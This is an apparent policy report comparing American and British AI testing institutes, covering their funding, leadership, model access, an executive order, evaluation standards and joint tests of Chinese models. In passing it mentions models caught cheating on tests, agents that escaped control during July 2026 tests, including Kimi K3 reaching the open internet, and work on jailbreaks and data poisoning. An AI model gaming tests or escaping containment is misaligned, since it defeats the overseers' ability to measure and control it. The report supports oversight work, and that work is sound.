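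Comparisons with Britain also depend on which figure is used for CAISI's budget. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so the two accounts roughly agree on AISI's budget. The distinction between yearly funding and a loan matters for a new institute, because a researcher deciding whether to leave a well-paid job will want to know whether the post will exist in two years.

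AISI and CAISI both need people with the skills to work for a frontier developer, and often need people who have worked for one. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but the White House had him removed four days later. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that he was forced out after the White House realised where he had worked. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time.

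A director who had just left Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic's models. The usual remedies are to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. If past employment at a developer disqualifies a person, either always or whenever that developer is out of favour, an institute loses many of the people best able to do the work.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science and came from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. A department official said his appointment had always been interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November.

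Adam Beaumont, appointed interim director of AISI in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Someone with that background already has the trust of the agencies whose secrets AISI needs, but may be less inclined than an academic to publish.

### Access to models

The American institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements covered only some frontier developers and did not provide for public access to the results.

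In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

Three of the terms that CAISI gets from developers make a large difference to what it can test:

- Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.
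- They waive their terms of service, which would normally forbid testers from trying to jailbreak a model.
- CAISI shares its results with them in confidence, so that they can fix a weakness before others learn of it.

The confidentiality has a cost, since outsiders can't tell whether a developer acted on what it learned.

The White House had CAISI take the announcement down in May, soon after it was posted, while officials finished an executive order on AI security, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The story doesn't suggest that the agreements had ended.

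AISI's access is voluntary too. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes British government agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere that all include commitments to work with AISI. In November 2025, AISI began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers shared data and joint publications.

Beaumont believes that developers keep cooperating because AISI's tests are rigorous and reflect real risks. Developers also benefit from working with AISI. In 2025, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks. AISI and Anthropic also ran what was then the largest study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data to create a hidden weakness.

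Transformer compared what OpenAI and Anthropic published about their leading models in mid-2026. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. This probably partly reflects the difference in staff and money between the two institutes, but it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because CAISI may have confidentially reported problems that the companies didn't publish.

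The two institutes also have an agreement to share research and testing, and have jointly tested several models, starting in 2024. But a developer that works with one institute doesn't have to work with the other, and no law in either country prevents it from withdrawing from both.

### The software behind the tests

A new institute can save a lot of work by using AISI's software. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a toolkit for setting up tests, running them on different models, scoring the results and keeping detailed records. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own system. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and other governments' testers have also adopted it.

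Inspect doesn't provide everything a testing body needs. AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook that describes the rest in five layers:

| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Tests that others can repeat and that work on models from different developers |
| Isolate | Sealed environments, with containment that matches the danger of the test |
| Connect | Controlled access to developers' models, with records of use and cost |
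| Run | The computers, data and tools that each researcher works with |
| Scale | Enough computing power to run the largest open-weight models |

AISI presents the playbook as a guide for organisations that want to build their own AISI. Those organisations should probably read the second layer together with AISI's report on its July 2026 incident, when it gave agents more internet access than its precautions could handle. The code is free, but a small institute would still need engineers to maintain it and security staff to monitor the models.

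### Secure facilities and links to the security services

To judge whether a model's advice on a weapon is correct, the tester has to know the right answer, which a government may have classified. The tester also needs somewhere secure to store the model's answers, since a correct one would be dangerous.

AISI relies on partners for much of this expertise. It works on dual-use science with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence. It works on hacking with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority for cyber security. In 2025 it ran exercises with national security agencies to prepare them for more capable models.

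CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together specialists from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Members can take part in CAISI's evaluations and use the findings in their own work. In principle this is efficient, because CAISI supplies the skill in testing models while the Department of Energy supplies the knowledge of nuclear weapons. But it works only as long as the bigger agencies want CAISI as chair. In June 2026 the president gave the most sensitive part of the work to one of those agencies.

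### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

A classified process measures how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition, and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

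The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so officials may have the model more than 30 days before the public does. For example, if a company planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone on 1 November, the government could get access on 1 September, 61 days before the public release. That is enough time for many attempts at a cyber range. The order does not require the company to wait for the results, and it expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

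Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training models on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking them for faults. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much outside scrutiny to allow.

The definition of a covered model also depends entirely on hacking ability, so a model that gave exceptional help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI's evaluations cover biology and chemistry as well, so the order doesn't replace all of CAISI's work.

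The order never mentions CAISI. It puts the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security in charge and gives NIST's director only a consultative role. According to the Wall Street Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, although the Commerce Department was (NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). However, Transformer heard that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards for AI models that the White House was preparing.

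The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. The order also provides no new money. And by collecting sensitive details about the most capable models in one place, the government would create an attractive target for spies.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. The White House had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported the delay. The order shows what the framework was supposed to contain, but the public can't check which developers joined, where the NSA set the threshold or what happens when a model crosses it.

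### An example of CAISI's published work

The evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of what CAISI can produce when it is free to publish. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and released the results on 1 May. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

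To combine results from different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50%. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together from the models' successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

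The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly withheld | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 nearly kept up on the public tests and fell far behind on the others. It may have seen some of the public tasks in training, but the table doesn't prove this, because the public tests may simply be too easy to separate strong models. Either way, a government that relied on the developer's figures would have thought China was about six months closer to the American frontier than CAISI's tests suggest.

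As an American agency, CAISI has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag behind, but it took two sensible precautions against bias. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. The eight-month figure still depends on which subjects CAISI included and on its decision to weight them equally. In mathematics, for example, V4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three tests.

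The hacking result is less reliable than the others. CAISI estimated V4's score of 32% from only some of the tasks. It also limited each attempt to a million tokens, weighted by type, which AISI's experiments suggest is too few for some hacking tasks. Using the same limit for every model makes the comparison fairer, but a higher limit could have changed both the scores and the gap between models. CAISI ran these tests of the Chinese model with Inspect, which is British software.

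### Freedom to publish

A month after the DeepSeek report, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI continued testing models and advising agencies in private.

The halt was not complete. On 17 July, CAISI (2026) released a summary of its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Like AISI, it found the model's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed six days later.

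GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are both Chinese, so the restriction may have fallen mainly on reports about American models. Under its earlier name, the institute had published pre-release tests of American models that it ran jointly with AISI. But some work on Chinese models seems to have stayed private too. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Department to ask why the White House had removed two directors of CAISI and blocked its reports. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had refused to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content, a subject the AI Action Plan specifically told NIST to study.

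CAISI had trouble publishing results even before the halt. The former State Department official writing in Just Security recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then "languish[ed]" inside the government. He would have liked them published much faster because customers were deciding at the time whether to use the model.

There are good reasons to delay some reports or remove dangerous details from them. A detailed report on how a model breaks into a network could help someone do the same, and developers may refuse to share unreleased models if a competitor can soon read about them. Neither reason explains why CAISI should publish nothing about how well an American model's safeguards work once the model is on sale. By November, Associated Press described the centre as having stopped publishing its safety research, though in October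 it had joined the NSA and another agency in issuing advice on handling incidents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

AISI publishes far more than CAISI. It has named the models it caught cheating and described in detail its own failure in July 2026. But its Trends Report left the models unnamed, so even AISI withholds some of what it knows from the public. Like CAISI, it has no statutory protection, so a few officials could end its freedom to publish, as happened at CAISI.

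### Bills to put CAISI into law

The House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act in the last week of June 2026. The bill would write CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, double what Congress gives it now. Some members wanted closer to $100 million, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do much the same as now, "but maybe a little bit better".

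A more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated as a draft. It would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then license and oversee private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it also limited what states could do about AI. Its sponsors have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

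A law would make it harder for an administration to abolish CAISI or change its purpose. It would not necessarily have prevented the events of 2026, because a president can still replace a director unless Congress restricts the grounds for removal, and officials can still hold back a report unless the law requires its publication. An authorisation of $100 million would not guarantee the money, because Congress decides spending in separate appropriations bills.

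Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Many of the incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. They have not agreed which committee should lead, and some have lobbied against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

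## Agreeing on common test methods and standards

A government can't properly compare a developer's safety figures with its own institute's unless both measured the same thing in much the same way. DeepSeek's figures put its V4 model two months behind the American frontier and CAISI's put it eight months behind, but the two organizations used different sets of tests. Even on the same test, two competent teams can get very different scores for one model.

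### One model, several scores

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task in a hacking test on a single attempt, and three teams each give it five independent attempts per task (invented figures). The first team averages all the attempts and gets about 30%. The second counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds and gets 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). The third requires at least three successes and gets 16%. All three results are correct, but the 83% is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 16% to a company that needs dependable results.

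The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government testing bodies, covers many other reasons for different scores:

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction that suits one model may confuse another |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises the score, especially in advanced mathematics |
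| Provider | Companies that host the same model may run a compressed version or let it read less text at once |
| Safeguards | A refusal can count as a failure even if the model has the skill |
| Grader | Two automated graders may mark the same open-ended answer differently |

A model can give different answers to the same prompt under identical settings. Its output can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its choices, partly because of how the provider groups requests together.

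The Network recommends that everyone use the same settings for marking answers, but whether models should produce those answers under the same settings depends on the purpose of the test. A team that wants to know whether a particular prompt works better on model A or model B must give both models that prompt. A team that wants to know the most each model can do has to adapt the prompt to each, since a badly suited prompt is a poor test of a model's ability.

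The Network describes tuning prompts on the tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests starting with two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. On a small test, this split makes the final score imprecise. If 10 of 40 tasks remain and the model solves five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. The Network accepts that the number of tasks matters more than the percentage, so a team with thousands of tasks can keep far more of them for the final score.

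An institute's new results can also be hard to compare with its own earlier ones. CAISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and warned that readers could not directly compare the model's censorship scores with those in an earlier CAISI report, because the set of questions had changed. The Network recommends numbering the versions of a test and keeping full records of each run, including the model version, provider and settings. Another team can then at least find out why its score differs.

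### The international network

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026. The Network dropped "safety" from its name around the time of its December 2025 meeting in San Diego. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the new name as a sign of longer-term work on rigorous, comparable methods.

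Members have their own reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence among CAISI's aims. Such aims don't prevent members from agreeing on how to calculate a margin of error, but they could make it harder to agree on which dangers to test for.

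The Network's first three joint exercises mainly exposed faults in the test methods. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. In early 2025 Singapore led an exercise in which members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones.

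The third exercise, which AISI reported in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and AISI led the work on hacking. The members focused on problems in running such tests and did not try to rank the models.

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, set out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should:

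- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- publish enough about the method for others to repeat it
- match the settings to the purpose, whether that is best-case or ordinary performance
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- report uncertainty and make the test resemble real use
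- consider different languages and cultures

These points are hard to object to, which is probably why ten governments could agree on them. They left five questions open. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three members have since each written a paper on one of them. Canada's institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous test data and details of jailbreaks. France's would start from the decision a test is meant to inform, ask which results would change that decision, and run cheap tests before expensive ones. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use models inside applications, so testers need to examine the whole application.

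The other two questions are how flexible a template for reports should be and whether evaluations should use risk models. Only a risk model can connect a test score to an estimate of harm. But as some attendees in San Diego noted, evaluations don't always measure risk, since a test may only compare models on a public benchmark. The members have therefore agreed on much of how to produce a score, but not on whether testers should be able to say what harm it implies.

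The July 2026 guidance turned the February points into detailed advice for third-party evaluators, meaning testers that are neither developers nor government bodies. The advice is practical, but it covers only existing automated tests, mostly sets of questions, and leaves out how to interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents and safeguards, uplift trials, and measurements of propensity. These excluded evaluations matter most for frontier risk, because the best models passed expert level on AISI's question sets long ago.

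The Network plans to work on agents next. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the researcher Sayash Kapoor says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. For example, he says, a test that checks only whether an agent booked a flight will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

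AISI and CAISI are testing agents before an international method is ready. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability a week later, before the company's deadline for making the weights public. Governments and companies deciding whether to use the model could read the results almost at once. The drawback of testing so quickly was that features of the model's hosting limited the institutes to a few tests.

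ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards taking control of a target. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the final and most serious step, so it would have scored zero if the benchmark had counted only complete break-ins.

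The institutes also ran AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, with the usual limit of 100 million tokens:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the two best |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

If two models get ten attempts each, and one completes the attack once and the other six times, the difference is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.06 on Fisher's exact test). The average step reached also uses information from the failed attempts, so it's a better basis for comparing models.

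The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on CAISI's scale of overall hacking ability, but they used only ExploitBench, and its margin of error is wider than those of the other models. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure full ability. That was the right choice for comparing capability, but it doesn't show which model poses the greater risk, because the public gets the American models with safeguards on, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

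It is unclear why CAISI was able to publish this assessment after officials told it in June to stop, and the assessment doesn't explain. On 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials, including Cairncross, asking that CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The letter preceded the assessment, but that doesn't show it had any effect.

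Britain's involvement may have helped, since AISI already planned to test Kimi K3 once the weights were public and could have published its results without CAISI. But CAISI had released its summary on GLM-5.2 six days earlier without a British partner, so Britain's involvement can't be the whole explanation. The restriction may not have applied to most reports on Chinese models.

### From a laboratory method to a legal requirement

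Most methods begin with one team that needs to solve a problem. Other teams copy the method, and institutes turn it into guidance. A standards body may then make it a formal standard, which a law or contract can refer to.

| Stage | Who acts | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory practice | One testing team | AISI's protocol for capability elicitation | Published in July 2025 |
| Shared guidance | Several institutes | The Network's guidance, which cites AISI's work on elicitation | A year later |
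| Formal standard | ISO and IEC worldwide; CEN and CENELEC in Europe | ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, from 2023 | Typically about three years |
| Legal reference | Legislators, regulators or government buyers | The EU's rules for frontier models | Depends on politics |

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about 200-fold in the three years before a standard proposed today came out. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO and IEC developed their existing standards on AI risk, including 42001 and 23894, largely before frontier models emerged.

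NIST tries to shorten the early stages. Its draft *Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) came out for public comment in early 2026 and supplied much of the structure of the Network's guidance. It recommends that testers balance comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and affordable cost. The Network was still citing the initial draft in July.

Private bodies write most formal American standards, so NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations that prepares "zero drafts". These are early texts that a standards body can build on, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. One of the consortium's six task groups is writing zero drafts for AI testing, and another is developing templates for documenting models and tests.

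The EU's Code of Practice already requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but no formal European standard specifies how to show this for a frontier model. Under the AI Act, developers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested, and companies that follow it are presumed to comply. Producing one for frontier models could take some time. CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards the Commission had requested for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software.

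Until then, the AI Office has to judge for itself whether a developer's tests are good enough. The Network's guidance could help, since the EU helped develop it as a member. But developers' tests for dangerous capabilities often involve agents, and the guidance has little on testing those, so it will be of little use for some of the evidence the AI Office most needs to check.

Governments can also give companies a reason to take a test method seriously by using it when they buy AI. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, test AI for USAi, a platform for federal staff. CAISI will supply tools, advise on which benchmarks to use and how to interpret them, and help with trials in real government work. CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The announcement mentions no pass mark, but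 a company that wants federal customers will have a good reason to do well on any tests the checklists recommend.

Software can become a standard without a committee. For example, CAISI and METR already use AISI's Inspect. The Network's guidance recommends such tools, including Inspect and the Singaporean tool Moonshot, because they reduce programming errors and make results easier to repeat. Two teams using Inspect may still choose different prompts, budgets and graders. They will also share any fault in the software, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between teams using separate tools.

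Guidance can appear quickly under pressure. AISI and OpenAI both lost control of agents during tests in July 2026, and Khanna wrote that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August. On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry on them. Daws (2026) describes it in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models.

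Four days later CAISI, by then called CAISSI, and two American security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. These include blocking all network access except to an approved list of sites, planting "canaries", which raise an alarm if an agent goes where it shouldn't, and checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). A formal standard could hardly have appeared within three months of the July incidents, but companies are free to ignore voluntary practices.

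### Newer institutes and China

Australia's institute signed an agreement with AISI in May 2026 to work on evaluation methods and share findings. The Australian government has also published a short summary of the Network's guidance that is clear about what it leaves out (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*). Germany, which belongs to the Network only through the EU, issued a joint statement with Britain in June on cooperating over the risks of advanced AI. Such agreements let a country draw on AISI's experience before it has many testers of its own.

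China is not in the Network. Its nearest counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, brings together existing research organisations. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping promoted a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, promising cooperation across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia (Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026)). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) interprets this as part of an effort to set the rules for AI as well as to build it.

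If the new organisation develops test methods that differ from the Network's, a developer could choose whichever method gave the better result, and a country with no testers would struggle to tell which method to trust. Chinese companies also make several of the leading open-weight models, which people can run anywhere. Methods that only the Network's members accept will therefore leave out developers whose models those members most need to understand.

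### Standardising too early or too late

A standard written too early can lock in a bad method. Suppose a committee had fixed the token limit for hacking tests at 2.5 million in 2025, which would have looked reasonable. By summer 2026, using a higher limit increased AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. Every tester who followed the standard would have made the same large underestimate, and their agreement would have made the number look reliable.

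This is a good argument against fixing numbers that age quickly, but a standard can require testers to report their token limit without setting one. If disclosure is the only requirement, a developer can pick flattering settings and report them honestly. A better rule would require two results, one at a common reference setting and one from a serious attempt to get the model's best performance. AISI already does something similar with its token limits.

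Companies that help write a standard may also shape it to suit themselves, by favouring tests on which their models do well or paperwork that smaller rivals can't afford. NIST's consortium has about 280 members, and it is choosing new ones from technically capable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That doesn't prove companies have skewed its work, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had. Excluding developers would be a mistake, since they know the most about how their models fail. Publishing the drafts, along with who asked for which changes, would solve much of the problem with little effort.

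The lack of standards also favours developers, because each can choose its own tests and its own measure of success. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, describes an emerging consensus that governments and experts must promptly close the evaluation gap. The AI Office is already collecting companies' answers about safety and independent testing. If every company measures differently, officials can't tell whether a lower score means a safer model or a less demanding test.

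The case for waiting to set a standard is therefore much stronger for some parts of a test than for others. Nobody yet knows the best way to test an agent that may recognise the test, so a formal standard for doing so would probably be wrong within a year. But testers already agree that they should keep complete logs, reserve some tasks for the final score and check automated graders against human ones. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, which is often enough for a rule about keeping logs but too slow for a token limit.

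## Whether a national institute should do the testing

Common methods make test results easier to compare, but developers still run most of the tests themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations from 75 public system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, and finds that 68% of them were internal.

The case for giving the state more of this work predates the institutes. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems and pay outside researchers for part of the work. They predicted that otherwise companies would release harmful systems that governments had no tools to deal with, surprised politicians would write hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement to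 suit itself. When Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in October 2023, he argued that companies should not mark their own homework and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security.

The full argument has five premises:

1. Developers have reasons to understate the risks of their models.
2. Some tests need classified knowledge.
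3. Good test methods benefit everyone, so companies underfund them.
4. A government can't regulate what it can't assess.
5. A state body can get the access it needs.

Even if all five are true, a regulator, a security agency or a private auditor might still do the job better than an institute.

### Who has a reason to understate the risk

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model may have to delay a release or pay for new safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* argues that outside evaluators often have more legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. That choice matters because an accurate test for the wrong danger can still reassure people.

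Commercial pressure seems to have weakened some promises. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) reports that a July 2026 review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. But weakening a promise is different from reporting a false test result, and developers also have a reason to exaggerate their models' capabilities. DeepSeek's V4 model looked more capable in the company's own figures than in CAISI's. Customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, so a developer may want to advertise that skill even though it has a reason to play it down in a risk assessment.

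Governments have their own interests. CAISI has orders to promote the industry it tests, and the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments. Supporters of institutes can reply that a government and a developer have different biases, so people would know something was wrong if their results disagreed. This works only if both publish their results, and CAISI now mostly doesn't publish its assessments of American models.

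Private evaluators aren't always independent either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* finds that the same few outside testers appear in many developers' system cards, and that some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Whittlestone and Clark's prediction about industry funding has therefore partly come true. Public funding avoids this particular conflict of interest, which is the best reason to think a state body would be more independent.

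### Secrets and shared tools

AISI says that working out how a model could lead to harm often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods, and that state-backed evaluators are better placed to use it. This is hard to dispute for nuclear or biological weapons. But much of the most useful evidence so far has not required such information. A non-profit ran the main laboratory trial of novices, and the hacking benchmark that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3 came from a university.

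When a test does need classified knowledge, AISI and CAISI usually have to get it from bodies such as a defence laboratory or the Department of Energy. Those bodies could in principle run the tests themselves, but they would have to learn how to get the best performance out of a model, which is a different skill from knowing how a weapon works. The need for classified knowledge is therefore a strong reason for some part of the state to be involved, but a weaker reason for a separate institute.

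The *Gender Shades* project is a good precedent for the argument about shared methods. In 2018 it showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. Whittlestone and Clark point out that it built on a dataset and methods that NIST had developed earlier. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, has since played a similar role.

Companies do contribute to methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), for example, gives advice on designing outside evaluations. But private money may favour some kinds of work over others. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that frightening discoveries about a new model appeal to the media and to company founders, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic capability tests. Improvements in method, such as a better way to calculate a margin of error,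 will excite few people outside the field.

A government could pay for such work through grants without employing testers. Whittlestone and Clark accept some use of grants but want governments to set the aims and keep the core infrastructure. They expect in-house work to fit policy more closely and to train officials who can advise other departments. AISI's chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister, is an example of this benefit. Grants alone would probably produce good methods but leave ministers with nobody nearby to explain the results.

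### What companies do with outside findings

Better tests reduce risk only if someone acts on the results. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), four researchers searched the public record for signs that companies had acted on test results. They covered reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026.

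| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
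| Adverse findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 |
| Cases of binding action | 1 |

A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. The 86% therefore includes any problem that a company fixed without announcing it, which may happen when CAISI reports a weakness confidentially. Even if companies had quietly dealt with, hypothetically, half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, 43% of the significant findings would still have had none.

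Nobody outside the companies can tell how large the hidden share is. The researchers conclude that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, could make companies respond more consistently. Such rules would help both public and private testers.

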